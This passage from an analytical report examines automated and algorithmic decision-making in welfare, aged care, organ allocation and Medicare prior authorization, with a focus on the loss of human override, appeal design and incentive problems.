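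Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the agency for damages if it had violated their constitutional rights, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, far fewer than MiDAS had wrongly accused. A judge gave it final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended.

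### The Targeted Compliance Framework

In Robodebt and MiDAS, the agencies removed officials from most cases. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework kept an official in the process but took away their power to decide. The framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, applies the penalties.

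A person who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, and two checks on whether the tasks are suitable for them, they enter the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. At the third, the person loses the payment altogether and must wait four weeks before applying again.

Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to impose the penalty if a person had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official now had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

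Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had not considered the second question themselves, so the cancellations were unlawful.

The mistake began while DEWR was drafting the bill. Its policy team assumed its lawyers knew how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked what removing "must" would do and said a meeting on the bill was "critically important". DEWR replied that the bill was meant to support existing practice. The Ombudsman found no record that Services Australia pursued the question further.

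Routine checks then missed the fault. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, which it did, but those rules still reflected the old law. Services Australia checked whether staff decisions had a basis in legislation but assumed that the automatic step was lawful. More tests of the same kind would also have missed the fault. To find it, someone had to compare the new wording of the statute with the screen that officials used.

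Outside lawyers first warned DEWR about the cancellations by chance in September 2023, while advising it on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman accepted that the right course may have been unclear in September, but thought DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft. The Ombudsman also said that by waiting, DEWR had left job seekers to bear the risk. A pause would have done the department little harm by comparison, since it could have imposed any lawful penalties later.

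The Ombudsman put the number of people affected at 964. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* and some other reports give 9,642, apparently because they included the footnote number 2 that follows the figure in the Ombudsman's text. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) also gives 964 people, affected by 985 decisions. A figure of 300,000, from an analysis in the Guardian, concerns cancellations under a different section of the law.

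The group was small but unusually vulnerable. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% were First Nations people, compared with 16% of those using the main employment service. About a quarter had a recorded difficulty such as mental illness or homelessness, which an official might have considered if the software had allowed it. By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people about A$873,000, an average of about A$1,450 each. The Ombudsman called the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records to correct the government's error.

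The government has since promised to put people back into these decisions. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) says human decision-makers will consider a person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness, before reducing or cancelling a payment. Duggan's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* says the discretionary penalties remain on hold until about the first quarter of 2027. Two other kinds of penalty resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for people who do not re-establish contact within four weeks. The Antipoverty Centre says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that there were more than 80,000 of these in a single year before the pause, and that DEWR has not answered its questions about the restart.

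In 2022, Parliament also required DEWR to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers who deal with automated systems. More than four years later, DEWR is still considering comments on a draft. The Ombudsman found in 2026 that an Australian aged care system also left officials without a way to disagree with it, as Orange City Life reported in *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

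### South Africa's monthly grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020 for adults with almost no income. It pays R370 a month, about US$20, and millions of people apply. Every month, the South African Social Security Agency checks applicants by computer against tax, unemployment insurance and other government records, and the money entering their bank accounts. Anyone who receives more than R624 in a month fails the check.

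A bank balance can mislead, as an average can. If an applicant's sister sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the check would register R700 of income, even though the applicant had nothing left to live on. She could appeal, but the appeal body looked at the same records for the same month and did not let applicants submit new evidence, so it could catch mistakes in how the check was applied but not in the data.

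In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for two organisations that had challenged the rules, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. The court objected to the online-only application, the broad definition of income, the reliance on database and bank checks that shut out eligible people, and the bar on new evidence. It also found the income limit and the grant itself too low. Applicants did not benefit straight away because the government applied for leave to appeal, which under South African law ordinarily suspends a court's order until the appeal process ends.

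This case is harder than Robodebt because of the cost of checking applications. An agency that receives millions of applications a month cannot interview every applicant, and slow manual checks would leave hungry people waiting. Letting rejected applicants explain a bank transfer would cost much less, because officials would review only disputed cases.

### Food-stamp errors in the United States

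American states are buying AI to avoid a new federal charge for errors in food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program. A 2025 law makes the share of benefits that each state pays depend on its error rate, starting in October 2027.

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
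| 10% or more | 15% |

The steps make small improvements very valuable. A state that issues $3 billion in food stamps a year would pay $450 million at an error rate of 10%, but $300 million at 9.9%. Michigan's rate was just below 10%.

The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments above a small threshold, most of which result from honest mistakes by households or staff. A tool that detects a mistyped wage can help the family as well as the state, since the family may be due more. But the rate that determines the new charge covers only households that receive food stamps. Federal reviewers measure wrongful refusals and terminations separately, and these do not affect the charge.

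Suppose a tool flags a family whose income varies from month to month, and a caseworker asks for more payslips. If the family misses the deadline and loses its food stamps, the state has removed a case that might have counted as an error, even though the family may have qualified throughout. A state could therefore lower its official error rate while wrongly refusing more people, without anyone intending it. To find out whether an AI tool is working, a state would need to track what happens to flagged families, including those who drop out, as well as its error rate.

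### Nevada's drafted appeal rulings

Nevada has brought a language model into appeals against such decisions. In 2024 the state's employment department hired Google, for a little over $1 million, to build a system for unemployment appeals. A referee, the official who decides the appeal, still holds the hearing and questions the claimant and the employer. The model then compares the transcript and documents with state law and earlier rulings, and drafts a decision on whether the claimant should get benefits. The referee reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and issues the ruling.

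Christopher Sewell, the department's director at the time, said no ruling would go out without human review. The department expected the system to cut the time needed for a ruling from several hours to as little as five minutes in some cases. An hour of testimony runs to perhaps 9,000 words and takes more than half an hour to read, so a referee who spends five minutes on a ruling has time to read the draft but not to check it against the transcript.

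Unlike the British caseworkers who rely on asylum summaries, she was in the hearing, so she may notice if the draft gets the testimony wrong. She is less likely to notice if she hears several cases a day and reviews the drafts a week later. Writing the ruling herself would also have forced her to work out which witness she believed and why, whereas with a draft she starts from the model's answer.

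A missed error could be hard to correct afterwards. Courts in Nevada generally accept the facts found in an unemployment appeal if evidence supports them, and concentrate on the law. If a worker testified that her manager sent her home, but the model wrote that she had walked out and the referee did not correct it, a judge might uphold that finding because the employer's account supported it.

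## Setting a person's level of care by formula

Older and disabled people who need help at home often rely on an agency to pay for it, and the agency decides how much to pay for. Nurses and social workers once made most of these decisions by talking to the person and using their own judgement. Some agencies now use a formula that turns answers about a person's health and daily life into hours of care or a sum of money. Mistakes in these decisions are harder to prove than in Robodebt, where a payslip could show that a debt was false. No document records how much help a person with Parkinson's disease needs to wash and dress, so the best evidence that a formula is wrong is often the opinion of a professional who has met the person.

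Australia's aged care system offers the clearest public record of a government taking away professionals' power to act on such an opinion.

### How an interview becomes a funding level

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians who need ongoing care at home have applied to the Support at Home programme. It has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A mistake of one level can change a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

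An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The questions cover everyday tasks, medication, memory, behaviour, mood, safety at home and any family carer, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* (2025). Some answers prompt the assessor to use one or more of 11 established clinical instruments, such as a depression scale or a memory test. An interview can take three hours if the person has complex needs. Assessors conduct about 24% of interviews by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

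An algorithm then assigns the funding level in three steps. It identifies what the person can do, accounts for how well their needs are already met, and adjusts for factors that make their care more complicated than that of similar people. The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, describe the first two steps. The third uses regression equations, which are not in the rules. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that the department says the tool is not AI because it applies fixed rules to the assessor's answers.

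The algorithm does not use anything the assessor writes in the free-text boxes. If a man can walk to the bathroom in the morning but not in the evening, when his medication has worn off, the assessor can explain this in a box, but only the coded answer about walking affects his funding. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the boxes still help the assessor write a support plan, which recommends services to the person. However, the plan has to fit the funding the algorithm has already set.

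A second algorithm decides how urgently the person needs the money, and so how long they wait for it. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. One was a woman with a progressive neurological disease, whose family complained that she would wait 10 to 11 months, Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports. John Wilson, a 91-year-old, was treated as a low priority and died before any funding arrived, according to SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'*. Individual cases can't establish how often the algorithm ranks people wrongly, but these show why a mistake about priority can matter as much as one about money.

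### How assessors lost the override

The department began developing the IAT in 2020. In 2022 assessors tested it on actors playing older people, and they could override its results. A national trial followed in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 real assessments over three months.

The department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to check whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system. In 2026 the department released the consultants' report with other internal papers, including Blackwood's *Dot points on override* (2026), an email from the official in charge of the assessment system. The consultants mainly considered a system that would run alongside existing funding decisions, and treated the possibility that a person would still make the final decision as an important limit on their opinion. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to examine whether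 the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker".

The consultants also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the depression scale and two incontinence scales in fewer than 3% of assessments, or at most about 660 people each. The consultants thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for using them. The lack of memory test results is more worrying, because assessors seldom used the tests in the first half of the trial and the department had to remind them to. An algorithm built on those data would have had less information about people with dementia.

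Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government, while preparing its 2024–25 budget, decided to remove the override. HelloCare (2025) reports that a workforce guide from May 2025 still told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's results and add their own recommendations. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, called the final system a betrayal of what the group had intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

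The department told assessors about the change on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Under the new edition of their manual, they could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not override it to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. The override button stayed in the software, and assessors had to enter a reason when they used it. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers, as part of managing their contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first, but a contractor would still have had good reason to discourage its staff from overriding the tool.

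The department also prepared answers to questions it expected, including how anyone could know that the algorithm would give the right result once assessors could no longer use clinical judgement. Its suggested reply was that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". Taylor Fry had not examined whether the system could work without a human decision-maker when it reviewed those same assessments. A large sample can help to build a formula, but it doesn't show how often the formula is wrong or whether an assessor would notice.

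Another expected question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, though they were told to consider culturally appropriate assessment tools, such as a memory test developed with Indigenous Australians in the Kimberley region.

### Who decides the level

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an assessment delegate decides each person's level of care. The department argued that the delegate had to accept the algorithm's result because the rules prescribe the criteria for every level. Senator Paul Scarr disputed this in March 2026, arguing in *Senate Speech* that the rules never mention overriding the result and that only the user guide forbids it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later agreed with the department that the law gives assessors no power to substitute their own result. That seems the better reading, because a delegate who must apply fixed criteria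 does not gain the power to override the result just because the rules don't forbid it.

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately described the person, not to determine the algorithm's outcome.

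On this account, the delegate still has to check the assessment for mistakes, because a level based on a wrong answer is itself wrong. But until the end of June 2026, the software locked each assessment once the assessor had finalised it, so a delegate who spotted a mistake could not send it back. The delegate had to approve the result and then ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. Officials at the hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

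### The government's case for a formula

Greg Pugh, the official responsible for home support, told senators that the old system gave people with similar needs "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors had approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest of the four levels, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. Pugh also cited A$4 billion of unspent package money as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

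The regional figures are the better evidence. Some areas have older and sicker populations, but a gap that large probably also reflects differences between assessors. A person could lose thousands of dollars a year because of where they lived. Studies of other systems have also found that overrides can make decisions less accurate, so the government had reason to doubt that unlimited discretion would fix the tool's mistakes.

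The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funding unused when they don't need it, but also when no local provider has a carer available or when they are saving it for when they are more ill. When MPs criticised the government for underspending on home care in the first year of the new programme, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity.

A formula also makes decisions consistent, but not necessarily right. If it gives too little weight to choking, it will underfund people with motor neurone disease equally in every state. The assessors' answers used in the formula can also vary, because two assessors may disagree about whether the same person can shower safely, especially if one of them assesses by telephone.

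According to the Hindustan Times article, the government could have tested whether the levels were right by having researchers assess many older people, record the services they then received, and see which amounts of care led to good results for people with different needs. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person would need from that person's answers. The article also says that errors in the 11 clinical instruments compound when the tool combines them. That depends on the kind of error. Random errors can partly cancel out, but if several instruments all miss the same problem, combining them won't reveal it.

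Officials also acknowledged that they had neither consulted anyone outside government on the final algorithm nor had it audited, according to Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

### Requests for review

People who disagree with their level can ask the department to reconsider it within 28 days. By the Senate hearing, about 800 people had done so, and the department had finished 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that by early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. It had finished 606 reviews and changed 132 decisions, or 22%, although the outcomes it listed add up to only 541.

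These figures don't give the tool's error rate. Assessors made more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if the number stayed similar afterwards, fewer than one person in a hundred asked for a review. People who ask are more likely than others to have been underfunded, which pushes the figure up. Many others never ask, because they are ill, don't understand how the tool scored them or fear a long dispute, and someone who received too much has no reason to complain. The reviewer has to apply the same rules, so a review can correct a wrong answer about walking but presumably not a formula that gives walking too little weight.

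Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 results it considers incorrect, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, so they have an interest in finding underassessment. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, has no such interest but reached a similar view. The Inspector-General's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among the features of the programme that are "all too often accelerating decline" in older people.

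### Workarounds instead of an override

The department responded by making it easier to change the answers. From 29 June 2026, delegates could return an assessment to the assessor for amendment and see both the original and revised results, as The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reported. Earlier that month, the department had begun giving assessors more information about how their answers affect the outcome.

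Editing lets an assessor add a fall she forgot to record, but it doesn't help when every answer is correct and the level is still too low. An assessor who now knows which answers matter may then be tempted to describe the person as slightly worse until the software produces the level she thinks is right. She would in effect be overriding the tool, but the record would show only a corrected assessment. The department would then be refining its algorithm with answers that assessors had adjusted to get round it. An open override with a written reason would at least have shown the department where the formula was failing.

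The government also ordered a rapid review of how the tool sets priorities, but excluded human oversight from it, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). In July Rae promised that assessors would be able to refer results they thought wrong to the department, as Egan reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026). In October the government announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. This may help in the worst cases, but assessors still will not be able to correct a result themselves, and the person will have to wait while someone who has never met them considers the file.

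### The Ombudsman and parliament

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published a report on the system on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had run it unreasonably and that a reasonable person would lack confidence in its fairness. He wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand" key parts of the legal framework it had created, as quoted in Orange City Life. The department had also not ensured that assessment organisations met their quality-control obligations, or checked whether all their assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. These failures weaken the government's case for the formula, because its results can be only as reliable as the answers assessors give it.

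Anderson's findings concern the law, the consultation, the explanations and the safeguards. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The tool may set better levels on average than assessors used to, but the department hasn't shown that it does. The department told Anderson that it had used the 2023 trial and the assessments from 2024–25 to improve the algorithm. He replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

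The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had not followed the Robodebt inquiry's recommendation to publish business rules and algorithms. In October 2025 an official had written in an internal email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, since anyone with the equations could follow the calculation, but almost nobody outside the department had them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use this information to reproduce a person's result.

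He made ten recommendations. One was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests, but the department only "noted" it.

A Senate committee reached the same conclusion in an interim report in November. One of its 19 recommendations on Support at Home was to change the law immediately to allow an override at the point of assessment. The Senate had already passed a bill to do this on 2 July, with support from the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock, according to Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill must still pass the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking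 it there.

According to Aged Care Insite, the bill would let assessors override the tool when it has underestimated a person's needs or priority. Allowing only upward changes would protect people from underestimates, which are the more dangerous mistake, but it would steadily raise costs and leave overestimates in place. It could also bring back some of the regional differences that the government wanted to end, if assessors in some areas used the override more freely than those in others. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish it in the first half of 2027. Unlike the Ombudsman, the reviewers could compare the tool's results with the judgement of clinicians who have examined the same people. If they don't, parliament will have to choose between the tool and its assessors without knowing which is more often right.

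### Arkansas and Idaho

Two American states had tried something similar years earlier, and people who lost care sued them. Both cases involved Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, which pays for home carers for some disabled and older people.

In Arkansas, nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of care they needed. From 2016, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers, and a person's group determined their hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and relies on a carer to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Nurses could previously adjust the hours in a case like hers, but now they could only report the result. The state defended the change as fairer than relying on each nurse's judgement, much as the Australian government later defended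 its own.

Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas found that the algorithm could produce strange results even when it worked as designed. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The lawsuits also exposed errors by the company that installed the software. It had failed to account properly for diabetes, and a mistake in coding cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours of care. The nurses who met those people could see that the hours were too low, but they had no access to the code and no power to change the result.

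A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's letters had not explained the cuts well enough. In 2017, in a separate case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. The state had probably broken its rule-making law, because it had not properly told the public that a formula would replace the nurses' discretion. In 2018 a lower court barred the state from using the algorithm until it had adopted it lawfully, and the state moved to a different assessment system the following year. The rulings concerned how Arkansas had introduced and explained the formula. No court decided how many hours of care Dobbs needed or ruled that nurses must have the final word.

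In Idaho a court did examine the formula itself. The state gives adults with developmental disabilities an individual budget for their care, and used a statistical tool to calculate it from an assessment of their abilities and needs. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to show people how it had calculated the new figures, claiming that the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on their behalf in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

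The tool's developers had looked for assessment answers that predicted what the state had spent on people in the past. They had to discard most of the spending records because they were incomplete or implausible, which left a small sample that might not resemble the people whose budgets the tool would set. Even with complete and accurate records, a model that predicts average spending well can set far too low a budget for someone with an unusual combination of needs, and it repeats any underfunding in the records.

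In 2016 the federal judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held that the tool was so unreliable that using it to set budgets was arbitrary and violated people's constitutional right to due process. Being able to appeal did not make this use constitutional, because people could not effectively challenge a figure without knowing how the state had reached it. In a settlement the court approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to develop a new way of setting budgets.

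Australia is planning a tool similar to Idaho's for its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for people with permanent disabilities. An assessor would measure a person's support needs, and a computer-guided tool would then generate their budget, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The scoring would use weights that the government has not published. Critics call the plan "robo-planning". The plan need not repeat Idaho's mistakes, and a formula can give people with similar disabilities more equal budgets. The government could publish the weights and compare the tool's budgets with what people need before it decides whether planners may depart from those budgets. In aged care, it removed the override first, and the independent review will come more than a year later.

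### Ranking patients for a liver

The argument for letting a formula decide is stronger when professionals are dividing up a fixed supply. Each donated liver can usually save only one adult, so a doctor who moves her own patient up the waiting list moves down another doctor's patient, whom she may never have heard of.

Since 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in Britain, has used a Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many donated livers to patients across the country. A formula estimates how long each patient would live over the next five years with the liver and without it, and the difference is their score. The patient with the highest score is generally offered the liver first. The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

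The five-year limit has a large effect on younger patients, as an example with invented figures shows.

| Expected years of life in the next five | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| With the transplant | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Without the transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Score | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The older patient is offered the liver because they are more likely to die soon without it. There is a good case for that, since the younger patient has a better chance of surviving until another liver becomes available. But the younger patient might live 40 years with a transplant, and the score counts at most five of those years. Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that this makes it very hard for young adults to reach the top of the list, even when they are seriously ill. Doctors have also criticised the score for underestimating the needs of some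 patients with liver cancer.

NHS Blood and Transplant has replied that fewer people have died on the waiting list since it introduced the score, which was the scheme's aim. This doesn't fully answer the critics, because total deaths can fall while one group waits longer than before. The organisation could answer them by publishing results for each age group and explaining why it prefers a five-year limit to a longer one. Forecasts are less reliable over longer periods, which is a reason to have a limit but doesn't show that it should be five years.

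A surgeon may turn down a liver that is unsuitable for a patient, but cannot raise a score that she thinks is too low. If the formula treats young adults unfairly, letting surgeons raise their own patients' scores would mostly help those with the most persuasive surgeons. The remedy is to change the formula for everyone, so doctors who see it fail need a way to report the problem to those who can revise it. Australia's priority algorithm has a similar problem, because moving one person up the queue for home care makes others wait longer. The funding level is different, because the government can spend more on someone whom the tool has underassessed without taking care away from anyone else on the list.

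## Approving medical treatment through contractors' AI

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, is testing a system in which software may approve a treatment by itself but a clinician has to review every refusal. This is nearly the reverse of Australian aged care, where assessors lost the power to overrule a formula. However, the Medicare clinician works for a private company, and the government pays that company only for refusals.

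Most American insurers use prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment to be sure of payment. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, rarely used it. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot of prior authorization in six states for services it considers prone to fraud or overuse. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. A different company reviews requests in each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

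The 13 services include steroid injections into the spine for back pain, surgery for spinal fractures, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. About 207,500 people in the six states received a service on the original list in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Most of the patients who need approval under WISeR want treatment for pain. Skin substitutes are CMS's best case for requiring prior authorization, because Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. But most of that rise came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not affect. CMS has separately cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, and expects the cut to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%.

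### How a request becomes a refusal

Suppose a doctor wants to implant a nerve stimulator in a 74-year-old woman with chronic back pain. He sends her records to the company, directly or through the contractor that handles Medicare claims in his state. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger her life or health. If her records meet Medicare's existing coverage rules, the company approves the request, and the approval lasts 120 days. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

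If the company refuses, it must explain why. The doctor can resubmit the request with more evidence as often as he likes, and can ask to discuss it with a reviewer who knows the specialty. He cannot appeal yet, because Medicare's appeal rights apply to claims for payment. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says he can instead operate, submit a claim that Medicare will deny, and appeal the denial. Few doctors or patients are likely to risk the cost of an operation to be able to appeal.

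The doctor may also skip prior authorization. If he does, the company reviews the claim after he has treated the patient but before Medicare pays him. He has 45 days to send the patient's records, and Medicare denies the claim if he misses the deadline.

### What the clinician's review protects

Requiring a clinician's review only for refusals makes sense if a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong approval. A patient refused a necessary operation may spend months in pain, while a wrong approval usually costs Medicare money. But a wrong approval can also harm the patient, who may have spinal surgery she didn't need, and no clinician at the company has to look at her file first.

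The rule prevents fully automatic refusals, which would be comparable to MiDAS's fraud findings in Michigan. The clinician can also approve a request that the software has marked for refusal, but it is less clear how often she will. In its FAQ, CMS describes the clinician as making any recommendation to refuse, but its guide for the companies has her "confirm" that a request fails the criteria, which suggests that she may start from a refusal someone or something else has proposed. The guide doesn't set a minimum review time or require her to read the file before she sees the software's result. Automation bias could lead her to agree with the software too readily, and her employer loses a possible payment if she disagrees.

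Doctors report some mistakes that a careful reader should have caught. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, noted four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company refused the surgery because of numbness. An Arizona doctor who asked to give an injection in the neck received a refusal about the mid-back. Doctors suspect that AI garbled the records. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had not heard of any such errors. People misread files too, so these cases don't prove that software caused the mistakes. But if a clinician did review each file, the clinician missed basic errors.

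The rule also doesn't help a patient whose request goes unanswered, or whose doctor stops offering the treatment because the paperwork takes too long.

### What the government pays for a refusal

CMS pays the company a share of what each refusal is supposed to have saved. The guide sets out the calculation:

**Payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

- The benchmark is the average amount Medicare paid in that area for a visit involving the service, usually over the previous 12 months. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill.
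- The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in that state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare was already saving that money before the pilot.
- The payment rate of 25% is the same for every service and state.
- The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the company's score for accuracy, speed and other measures.

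KFF puts the average 2024 price of a nerve stimulator service at $17,200. If that is the benchmark and the discount is 5%, the saving is $16,340 and the company's quarter of it is $4,085.

| Company's quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one refusal | Payment for one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $4,085 | $0 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $3,881 | $0 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $3,677 | $0 |

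Falling from the top score band to the bottom therefore costs the company just over $400 per refusal. With 1,000 such refusals in a quarter, it would lose about $408,500, which it could earn back with 112 more refusals.

CMS argues that the design as a whole still rewards accuracy. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many requests the doctor submits, and bears the cost of handling each new one. If a later request or an appeal succeeds, the company gets nothing, and CMS takes back any payment already made. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

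The argument about costs is strongest for cheap treatments. If Medicare pays $300 for an injection, a refusal earns the company about $71 on the same assumptions, and paying a clinician to review the file twice could easily cost more than that. The argument is much weaker for the stimulator. If the company wrongly refuses five stimulators and doctors get four of those refusals reversed, the company still earns $4,085 from the fifth. That averages $817 per wrong refusal, before the cost of the extra reviews.

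CMS takes back money for a refusal only if the doctor persists and gets the refusal reversed. The doctor has to ask again within 120 days of the refusal, because the guide treats a later request as new. If a later request succeeds, the company apparently keeps its payment for the original refusal. The formula also ignores what the patient does instead. Dorota Gribbin, a doctor in New Jersey, told reporters that by the time an approval for back treatment arrived, one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive care. If the company had refused the treatment and the refusal had stood, CMS would have counted the full benchmark as money saved.

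That leaves removal from the pilot as the serious deterrent, and it works only if CMS finds wrong refusals and is willing to replace a company mid-contract. CMS had good reason to have these treatments checked, since traditional Medicare pays doctors for each one and so rewards them for doing too many. But it could have paid the companies a fixed fee for each correct decision, whether an approval or a refusal. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites an earlier programme for scheduled ambulance trips, which it says cut spending without harming access to care. Medicare's regular contractors reviewed those requests, so the programme is poor evidence about companies that earn money by refusing.

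### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If injections fell by 18% in the pilot states and by 3% elsewhere, for example, they would attribute the extra 15-percentage-point fall to the pilot. The method assumes that, without the pilot, use would have changed in the same way in both groups.

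Neprash and Barnett compared the first six months of 2026 with the previous two years, using a large database of patient records. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other services in the pilot fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay (2026). They found no significant change in services that CMS had planned to include but did not, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the fall.

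The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that the drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. For the other services, the drop shrank from 21% to 18%. Part of the early drop may therefore have been treatment that patients received late, or that doctors put off until they learned the new process.

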